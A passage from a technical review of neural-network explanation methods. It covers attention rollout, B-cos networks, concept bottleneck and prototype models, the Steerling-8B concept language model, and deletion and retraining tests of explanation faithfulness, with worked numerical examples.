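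In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this model too. The last row uses weights from networks that the researchers trained to make the same predictions as the originals but with different attention.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
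|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, and the alternative ones did much worse on all but anaemia. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. This doesn't establish that they explain a particular decision, because the test measures how useful they are to a different model. They also still correlate only weakly with leave-one-out, so anyone who claims that a certain word was responsible has to test that separately.

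*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to explain a model's decisions when other methods were designed to measure the importance of inputs. Later results support this objection. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of BERT classifiers on three datasets and found that attention weights were less faithful than sampled Shapley values on all three.

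### Attention rollout

A transformer has many attention layers, and by the later ones each position mixes information from many tokens. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the layers to estimate how much each input token reaches a later position. It also allows for skip connections. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual formula, which averages the attention weights A over the layer's parallel attention heads and mixes them equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the skip connection:

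Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Rollout then multiplies the matrices Â of all the layers. Suppose there are two tokens, and in every layer the first attends 60% to itself and 40% to the second, while the second attends 20% to the first and 80% to itself. After the mixing step, these shares become 80% and 20% for the first token, and 10% and 90% for the second. Over two layers, the first position draws 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66% from the first token and 34% from the second.

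After 12 such layers, the first token contributes 34% to the first position and 33% to the second, so rollout barely distinguishes the two positions. This happens because rollout repeatedly mixes non-negative shares, as the z⁺ rule does.

Rollout also covers only the attention layers and neglects the network's other components, as Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Even within attention it ignores the values, so a token with a large attention weight and a value of zero still gets credit. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's internal values evolve. Finally, because no step in rollout depends on the class being explained, it gives the same map for every class, unlike Grad-CAM, and cannot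 show why the network preferred one class to another.

### Graph networks

Graph networks process items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Gradients and LRP work on these networks, but an explanation may also need to show which links mattered. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) describes several explainers made for this purpose. GNNExplainer, for example, learns a mask over the links to select a small part of the graph, much as Fong and Vedaldi learned masks over pixels. According to Groß and colleagues, post-hoc methods like these often need careful tuning and can be fragile.

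### Additive models

The simplest network whose output splits exactly is an additive model:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

The model consists only of the constant b and these functions, each of which takes a single feature. In *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020), each function is a small neural network, and all the networks train together. A function of one feature can be plotted as a curve, showing, for instance, how a predicted risk rises with age and where it levels off. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another would not change any output. *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (2024) describes the usual way to remove this ambiguity, which is to require each function to average zero.

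Many of the disagreements between explanation methods disappear when a model's output is a sum of separate functions f_i, one for each feature. With the same baseline x', leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give feature i the contribution f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i). This holds however nonlinear each f_i is, because no feature changes the effect of another.

An additive model cannot represent interactions, however. Across its four masked inputs, (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the small network had an interaction of

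2 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 1

For any additive model, the same calculation gives

[b + f1(2) + f2(1)] - [b + f1(2) + f2(0)] - [b + f1(0) + f2(1)] + [b + f1(0) + f2(0)] = 0

Every term cancels, whatever the curves look like. An additive model must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of the four inputs, since its four errors together must account for the missing 1. LIME's equally weighted fit reaches this limit, with an error of exactly 0.25 on each input. Adding a function of both inputs would remove the error but bring back the question of how to divide the joint effect between them.

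Agarwal and colleagues found their models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. Their models are therefore a reasonable choice for tables of measurements with meaningful columns. Images need a different design because a single pixel means very little without its neighbours.

### BagNet: adding up evidence from patches

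BagNet, from Brendel and Bethge, allows interactions within small patches of an image but not between them. They modified ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit in the last layer depends only on a small patch, for example 33 by 33 pixels. A linear classifier turns each patch's features into a score for every class, and the average of a class's scores over all patches is its logit. This resembles class activation mapping, except that each score depends only on the pixels in its patch.

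Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that provided the most evidence to find out what the network had learned. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their text and so confused them with printed T-shirts. In one photograph it mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the strongest patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

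BagNet's drawback is that it ignores how the parts of an object fit together. An image of five separate wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle do not affect how much each wheel counts. BagNet still classifies photographs surprisingly well, which suggests that many of them can be recognised from local details alone. Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks by masking separate image patches, singly and together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, but more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. An additive explanation may therefore become less suitable as networks improve.

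BagNet's explanations are also exact only for whole patches. If x1 and x2 of the small network lay in the same patch, BagNet could compute the output of 2 correctly, but its explanation would attribute 2 to the patch without dividing it between the two inputs. If they were too far apart for any unit to receive both as input, BagNet could not represent their interaction.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks allow interactions across the whole input and still produce an exact split. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the ordinary weighted sum in each unit with

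B-cos(x; w) = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B-1)

The weight vector w has length one, and w · x is the usual weighted sum. The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The number B, often 2, sets how strongly the unit suppresses poorly aligned inputs. With B = 1, the unit is an ordinary weighted sum.

Suppose a unit has two equal weights of 0.707 and B = 2. At (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2.12 and the cosine is 0.95, so the output is their product, 2.01. The output is 1 at (2, 0), 0.5 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). The interaction is 2.01 - 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 0.51, which is not zero, so the unit is not additive.

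To explain the output, one multiplies the cosine factor into the weights. At (2, 1), both weights become 0.95 × 0.707 = 0.67, and multiplying them by the inputs gives contributions of 1.34 and 0.67, which add up to 2.01. The same step works for a whole layer. If a_k is the input to layer k, the layer computes W_k(a_k) a_k, where the matrix W_k(a_k) contains the rescaled weights. The full network is then

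f(x) = W_L(a_L) ... W_2(a_2) W_1(x) x = W(x) x

Multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix W(x), which depends on the input. Each feature's contribution to a logit is its value times its weight in the matching row of W(x). Because the units have no biases, these contributions add up exactly to the logit. Attention can be included in the product because, once its weights are known, it is also a matrix applied to the input. Böhle, Singh and colleagues therefore built B-cos vision transformers, whose maps include the feed-forward parts that rollout omits. As in CP-LRP, the attention weights are treated as fixed multipliers, so the map does not show why the network attended to one patch over another.

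### Why training aligns the weights

Around each input, a ReLU network also computes a linear map plus a bias term. For the small network at (2, 1), the map is (1, 1) and the bias is -1. Arya, Rao and colleagues note in *B-cosification* (2024) that such a map is usually hard for people to interpret, even in networks without biases. The maps of B-cos networks are easier to interpret because training encourages their weights to align with task-relevant patterns in the input.

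Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit cannot raise its output by making its weights larger, because its weight vector w has a fixed length. Its output never exceeds the length of the input x, and it reaches that maximum only when w points in the same direction as x. Böhle and colleagues train the network with a loss that rewards high logits for the correct class and low ones for all others. The network can produce a high logit only if units in every layer align with patterns typical of the class. Raising B increases the pressure to align, because it lowers the output of misaligned units. When the angle between w and x is 60 degrees, a unit produces half of its maximum output with B = 1 but only a quarter with B = 2.

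Böhle and colleagues illustrated the effect with two classification tasks, in which the same cluster of points had to be separated from different sets of points. The best weights for a linear classifier differed considerably between the tasks. With a large B, the weights pointed towards the shared cluster in both. The large-B weights therefore described what the class looks like, whereas the linear classifier's weights described how it differs from the other class.

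For photographs, one can display the rows of W(x) as colour images, which tend to resemble the object. Black pixels would get no credit, as with gradient times input, so B-cos networks add three inverted colour channels, 1 - r, 1 - g and 1 - b. The maps also work for units inside the network, several of which responded to watermarks, the kind of accidental clue that a classifier once used to identify horses in PASCAL VOC.

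The original B-cos networks lost up to about two percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and took up to 60% longer to train and run.

### Converting networks that already exist

Training a large interpretable network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert networks that are already trained. They can rewrite most of an ordinary network in B-cos form without changing its outputs. For example, they halve the first layer's colour weights and give the negated halves to the inverted channels. Raising B from 1 to 2 and removing the biases do change the outputs. Arya and colleagues tried introducing these two changes gradually, but making both at once and then training further worked about as well. The converted networks reached the same accuracy as B-cos networks trained from scratch, and did so about five times faster on average.

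They also converted CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions, by training the new version to reproduce the original's summaries of images. Even with a built-in explanation, someone still has to choose which quantity to explain. Explaining the similarity between a caption and the whole image produced diffuse maps, while giving more weight to the parts of the last layer that best matched the caption produced much sharper ones.

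Wang and colleagues extended conversion to language models. They took BERT and two similar models, removed the biases and the nonlinear function in the final classifier, set B to 1.5, and trained the resulting models directly on the task. A token's contribution is the sum of its embedding's entries, each multiplied by its weight in W(x). Accuracy fell by about one point on two datasets and by four on film reviews. They tested only classifiers, not models that generate text. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the design to image generators, and Groß and colleagues apply it to graphs.

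Converting a network into a B-cos model produces a new network that may have learned different things, so its explanations do not explain the original. Wang and colleagues found such a difference in a hate-speech classifier. In the test set, 49% of the texts containing the word "black" were labelled positive. The conventional model flagged 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 flagged 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 flagged 74%. The stronger alignment that comes with a higher B made the model rely on fewer words, including misleading ones. This made the bias worse, although the model's explanations also make it easier to notice.

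### Is an exact split an understandable one?

Many different splits can be exact. For the single B-cos unit at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, the familiar methods give:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.51 | 1.01 |

All the methods except leave-one-out are complete. The B-cos contributions follow the unit's own calculation but treat the cosine as a constant. Because the cosine depends on both inputs, the contributions don't predict what happens when an input changes. For example, x1 contributes 1.34, but the output with x1 alone, at (2, 0), is 1, because removing x2 also lowers the cosine.

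Groß and colleagues likewise separate exactness from interpretability. ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but their weights generally lack the alignment that makes a B-cos map readable. The case for B-cos maps therefore depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the algebra, so it needs experimental confirmation. In graphs, the split assigns every contribution to a node's features, so the links affect the result only through the weights. If a molecule's class depends on where two atoms sit on a ring, the map may highlight the right atoms without showing that their position mattered.

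For photographs, B-cos maps, like ordinary LRP maps, show where the evidence is but not what the network recognised there. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting the logit of a B-cos network into contributions from learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow", and then tracing each concept back to the pixels.

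## Can a network be built to decide through concepts or examples?

B-cos networks and the other designs in the previous section divide a score among parts of the input. But a radiologist who asks why a network graded a knee as severely arthritic may want an answer such as "because of a bone spur", which a map of pixels does not give. Two other designs can give such answers. A concept bottleneck network predicts named concepts and then uses only those predictions to make its decision. A prototype network compares parts of the input with examples from its training data.

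### Deciding from named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two functions. The first, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The second, f, turns those scores into the answer ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Every training example needs the correct answer y and a correct label c_j for each concept, because training penalises two kinds of error:

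loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

The first term measures errors in the answer and the second measures errors in the concepts, with λ setting the balance. Joint training minimises both terms at once. Sequential training trains g first, then trains f on g's scores. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's scores only when the network is in use.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

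| Training | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays but reduced it somewhat on birds. It also gave better concept scores than those extracted from an ordinary network after training. Bottleneck networks got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's internal values got 9.3% wrong.

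The main attraction is that a person can correct the network's concept scores while using it. Suppose a simplified knee model computes severity as 2 × spur + 1 × narrowing, and scores one X-ray 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing. The severity is 2.0, of which the spur contributes 1.8. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, and the severity falls to 0.2. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the network's mistaken concept scores with the true labels, which raised accuracy well above that of the ordinary network. The benefit depends on which concepts people check, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares designs under a fixed limit on the number of concepts a person may correct.

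These edits show how the network decides, but not what causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could still improve the predicted grade.

The list of concepts also limits what the explanation can express. For the small network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (2, 1), the concepts could be "x1 present" and "x2 present", with f a weighted sum of them. This model is additive, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of the four masked inputs. A third concept, "both present", removes the error, but someone has to think of it before training begins. The output of 2 is then 1 for "x1 present" plus 1 for "both present", and nobody has to divide the joint effect between the inputs.

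### When concept scores carry extra information

A concept score explains an answer only if it carries no information beyond the concept. Suppose two knees both have a bone spur, but one is grade 3 and the other grade 4. If g gives them spur scores of 0.8 and 0.9, f can learn to use that difference to tell the grades apart, even though both knees have the same concept label. Researchers call this leakage. The explanation would be "bone spur" for both knees and would omit whatever else in the X-ray produced the difference.

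*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the scores ĉ add to the yes-or-no concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) - H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. If the two grades are equally likely, knowing only that there is a spur leaves one bit of uncertainty about the grade. The exact score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats as a separate form of leakage.

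The first evidence came from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same X-ray and bird data. Its saliency maps showed that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. The bird labels make this likely because Koh and colleagues gave every training photograph of a species the same attributes, so "black wings" counts as correct even when the wings are not visible. A network can then get the attribute right by recognising the species from other features.

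In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that f can extract information about the answer or other concepts from continuous scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric reason. Computing a few concept scores projects the images onto a few directions, and images that were far apart often stay apart. The scores therefore preserve some of the images' structure, regardless of how the concepts are labelled.

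Recent tests are designed to measure the effect directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer. It then trains one classifier on the true labels of the least correlated concepts and another on the network's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain information that the labels do not.

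*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the network. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a network that still answers well must be getting its information another way. A bottleneck that models how concepts depend on one another showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" bottleneck, which gets its concepts without human annotation, leaked strongly because its last step reads continuous concept activations.

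The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Independent training also helps, because f learns from true labels and so cannot learn to treat 0.8 differently from 0.9. Both remedies can reduce accuracy. In the bird experiment, the error rate was about four percentage points lower with joint training than with independent training. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that joint training can adjust the concepts, but some of the gain may come from leakage.

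Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. A network can't recognise reptiles reliably if nobody labelled "scales", and real lists of concepts nearly always have such gaps. Letting the concept scores carry the missing information restores accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes calling leakage benign if the network still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trains the network to answer well when all its concepts are set to their true values.

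This is a good argument for using leaky networks, but a weaker one for trusting their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong, because if f receives only rounded concepts, they completely determine its answer, however short the list. The network will make more mistakes, but the person reading the concepts will see everything that f used.

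### Deciding by resemblance to examples

Prototype networks don't need concept labels. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). An ordinary convolutional network first turns a photograph into a grid of feature lists z, one for each position. The network also stores a set of prototypes, each of which is the feature list of a patch from a training photograph. For each prototype p_j, it finds the position in the new photograph that resembles the prototype most:

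s_j = max over z of log((‖z - p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z - p_j‖² + ε))

Here ‖z - p_j‖² is the squared distance between the two feature lists, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 scores about 0.1. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities:

S_c = Σ_j w_cj s_j

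The explanation shows the matching patches side by side, for example the head of the new bird next to the head of a training bird, with the points each match contributed. The sum of the points is exact, but the pictures may not show what the network compared.

One problem is that the box ProtoPNet draws around the bird's head may leave out part of what produced the match. ProtoPNet finds the match on a coarse grid and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe as an approximate visualisation. As with class activation maps, the features at one position can depend on pixels far outside the highlighted patch.

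Similarity is a second problem, because two patches can have similar features to the network without looking alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). They altered a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice, and a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. In a second experiment, JPEG compression changed the similarity scores, although the pictures looked much the same. So when an explanation shows two heads side by side, the network may have matched compression artefacts rather than the shape or colour that a reader would assume mattered.

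### Tracing learned concepts in both directions

FaCT, from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, addresses the location problem with a B-cos network that has a sparse autoencoder inserted between two layers. At each position, the autoencoder uses at most 8 to 32 of the 8,192 or 16,384 concepts it learned without labels. The later layers receive only the features rebuilt from those concepts.

The autoencoder's encoder has no bias terms, so under the B-cos arithmetic the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation, and the concepts' contributions add up to the logit. For a photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer supplied 4.3% of the logit.

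This helps explain mistakes that a single heatmap leaves unclear. When FaCT mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball, the concepts that contributed to both logits included balls, jerseys and limbs. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contribution, the logit fell faster than when they used other measures of importance. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. Although important, those concepts can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

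FaCT loses less than three percentage points of accuracy compared with the B-cos network it starts from. Its concepts are more consistent from image to image than that network's channels, scoring 0.37 against 0.09 on a measure that uses a separate vision model to compare the highlighted regions.

The concepts have no names until someone supplies them, and names can mislead here too. An automatic labelling tool called the ball concept "balls", which seems right, but called the limbs concept "flexible".

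### Concept bottlenecks for language models

A language model has to predict any word on any subject, so ten or a hundred concepts are far too few. Early attempts kept to narrow tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2025 that used ChatGPT to define concepts, such as "sport" and "business", for classifying reviews and news. Concept bottleneck generative models, from 2024, added an unnamed channel for whatever the named concepts miss. Backpack language models, from 2023, attach several "sense vectors" to each word instead of using named concepts. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a mixture of learned prototypes tied to groups of training examples.

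Madsen and colleagues work at the company Guide Labs, which built a much larger model, Steerling-8B. It has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so they built one automatically. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text. An algorithm grouped similar tags, a language model named the groups, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the entire training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

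Nine annotators checked whether the concepts mean something to people by looking only at each concept's most characteristic words. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In a second round, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The automatic names are therefore reasonable on the whole, but some of the concepts are incoherent.

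### An additive module with a remainder

Near its end, an ordinary language model has a list of numbers h for each position. It multiplies h by a list of weights W_y to get the logit for token y. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The part k is a weighted sum of the vectors for the named concepts. The part u is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and r is the remainder that neither captures. After its second stage of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. Because the last step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

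logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + r · W_y

Each concept's contribution is one term in these sums. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training penalizes the network unless at least one of the passage's tokens scores high for that concept. Other penalties discourage overlap between named and unnamed concepts and train the unnamed ones to reconstruct what the named ones leave out.

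The three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts are meaningless, because r is defined as whatever is left of h after subtracting k and u. Information can bypass the named concepts through u and r, so the module isn't a bottleneck in the sense of Koh and colleagues. Unlike FaCT, which discards what its concepts fail to reconstruct, Steerling-8B keeps it.

Madsen and colleagues also tested a stricter version, without the remainder, on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the remainder, so they kept the remainder. Their findings that interpretability reduces performance only slightly apply to that less strict version.

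To limit leakage, the model's concept scores were sometimes replaced with the true labels during training, a partial form of independent training. In a small trial, a language model rated how well concepts matched their names, and the rating fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5 when this replacement was phased out completely during the main stage of training. The final model phased it out only in the second stage, and its rating held at 3.77. This rating shows that a concept raises the probability of words that fit it, but the concept's activation may also carry other information.

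### Making absence familiar

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that all start masked, and at each step it fills in the one it is most confident about. Most language models write from left to right and are not trained on text with words blanked out, but masked tokens are ordinary inputs for Steerling-8B. Masking a word to measure its effect therefore avoids much of the problem of off-distribution inputs. Madsen and colleagues continued to mask users' questions as well as answers during instruction training, so that masked tokens would remain ordinary inputs for the finished assistant.

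Steerling-8B computes input attributions using Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word occur in training. The points between them are blends of a mask and a word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states the model was trained on. Masking the word outright and running the model again would avoid the blends.

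The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't show that a passage influenced the output.

### What does the concept module cost?

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept module, at sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each type they fitted a curve showing how the lowest achievable prediction error, or loss, falls with computing power C:

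L(C) = a · C^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster. Adding the module changed α from -0.060 to -0.070 for left-to-right models and from -0.053 to -0.072 for diffusion models. Models with concepts therefore appear to improve faster, but probably because the fixed list of concepts handicaps small models, an explanation Madsen and colleagues give themselves. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model. They conclude that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow.

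The evidence supports the claim that the concept models' performance penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but that range is narrower than the stated "three orders of magnitude". The computing budgets for the concept models in these fits differ by a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, so it is a useful check on the extrapolation. Its actual loss was 2.72, compared with a prediction of 2.61 from a curve that includes a minimum loss and about 2.25 from a curve without one.

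The comparison with other companies' models is less direct, because those models lack a concept module and also differ in data and design. They were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores, first for the base models and then after instruction training.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
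| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

As a base model, Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other six, or roughly 11% lower, and beats two of them. After instruction training, it is about 12 points below the average of the other five, or 26% lower. Less computing power may explain much of the gap, but the table doesn't show how much comes from that and how much from the module. The other models are also well behind the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether the design would work at that level.

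### How much passes through named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6% of a prediction passes through the concept module, rising to 89.3% after instruction training. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts:

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |r · W_y|)

The reported figure doesn't measure how much of a prediction passes through named concepts. If the named concepts contribute 3 to a logit, the unnamed ones -2 and the remainder 1, the formula gives 5/6, or 83%. It gives the same result if the named concepts contribute 0, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1. Training also fits the unnamed concepts to whatever the named ones miss, which raises the figure without making the prediction easier to understand.

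The separation between named and unnamed concepts is also unstable. The measure of their overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training but rose to 2.86 after instruction training. When the two overlap, the same information can be counted as named or unnamed, so a named concept may be important even if its measured contribution is small.

Steering separately tests whether the named concepts affect what Steerling-8B writes. For each of 72 random concepts, Madsen and colleagues added the concept's vector to the model's later layers and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. After the first stage of training, steering scored higher than describing the concept in the prompt for expression (1.07 against 0.91) but lower for quality (0.97 against 1.59). Text written without either method scored 1.11 for quality. About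 a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. The second stage of training included practice at responding to added vectors, and steering's scores rose to 1.25 for expression and 1.06 for quality. Named concepts can therefore change what the model writes, but these scores don't show how much the concepts contribute to unsteered text.

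## Which explanations are faithful when tested?

Researchers have no correct explanations to compare a method's output against. Samek and colleagues point out that only an expert who understood how the network decides could write one, and that expert would hardly need it. Researchers therefore change the input, the training data or the network, and check whether an explanation fits what happens. Every such test relies on assumptions, and some popular tests give maps high scores for properties that have little to do with the network.

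### Deleting the most important pixels first

Pixel-flipping, also called the deletion test, removes features from highest attribution to lowest and records the network's score after each removal. A fast fall suggests that the explanation is faithful. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the pixels with the highest attribution first, so a fast rise suggests faithfulness.

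For the network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (2, 1), removing x1 first lowers the output from 2 straight to 0, while removing x2 first lowers it to 1 and then 0. The test depends only on the order of removal, so any attribution that ranks x1 above x2 gets the best possible result, including the Shapley values (1.5, 0.5), the Integrated Gradients attributions (1.33, 0.67) and the absurd pair (100, -98).

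In 2021, Samek and colleagues used pixel-flipping to compare occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They filled each removed pixel by simple inpainting to avoid visible artefacts. All three methods did much better than a random order. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attributed to VGG-16's more explicit structure.

The curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first, but then levelled off. After 10% of the pixels were removed, a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its score but looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had picked out the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, and changing them lowered the score without removing the dog. A steep early fall can therefore mean that a map shows where the network is most sensitive but misses much of the evidence.

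Samek and colleagues also measured speed, in explanations per second:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |

LRP took about three times as long as running the network once. Integrated Gradients needed 25 evaluations for each image, and occlusion needed a new run for every position of its square, so finer occlusion maps would need even more runs. Newer hardware would speed up all three methods, but the large gap in speed comes mainly from the number of runs.

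### The fill changes the ranking

A deletion test has to fill in the removed pixels, so the choice of baseline affects the test as well as the explanation. *Back to the Baseline*, posted in December 2025, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for ResNet-50, using fills such as zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill, so someone could search for a fill that favours a particular method.

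Even a linear model has this problem. For f = x1 + 3x2 at the input (6, 1), setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3, so x1 looks more important. But adding the same random noise to either feature shifts the output three times as much for x2. *Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal when the fill is zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds uniform noise. Both rankings are valid, since gradient times input measures contribution and the plain gradient measures sensitivity, but the fill determines which one scores better on the test.

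Rankings from the insertion test are much more stable, but the stability comes from a flaw in the test. On average, 80% of a map's insertion score comes from images that are still far off-distribution, so a high score mostly reflects how quickly the map turns a strange image into a recognisable one. In the deletion test, most of the score comes from images that still resemble the training data.

Realistic fills can hide what a network relies on, whether they help produce an explanation or test one. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map ranks the snow highest. But when the test removes that snow, an image generator fills the gap with new snow, and the classifier's score barely falls. *Back to the Baseline* proposes optimising a fill image for each network so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. This fill removed information more efficiently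 than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. However, it differs greatly between networks, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to make the altered images familiar to the network. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the explanation method being evaluated to rank the pixels of every training and test image. It replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones lack.

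Replacing randomly chosen pixels shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 normally classified 76.7% of photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on.

On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that finds edges without using the network. Averaging with ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

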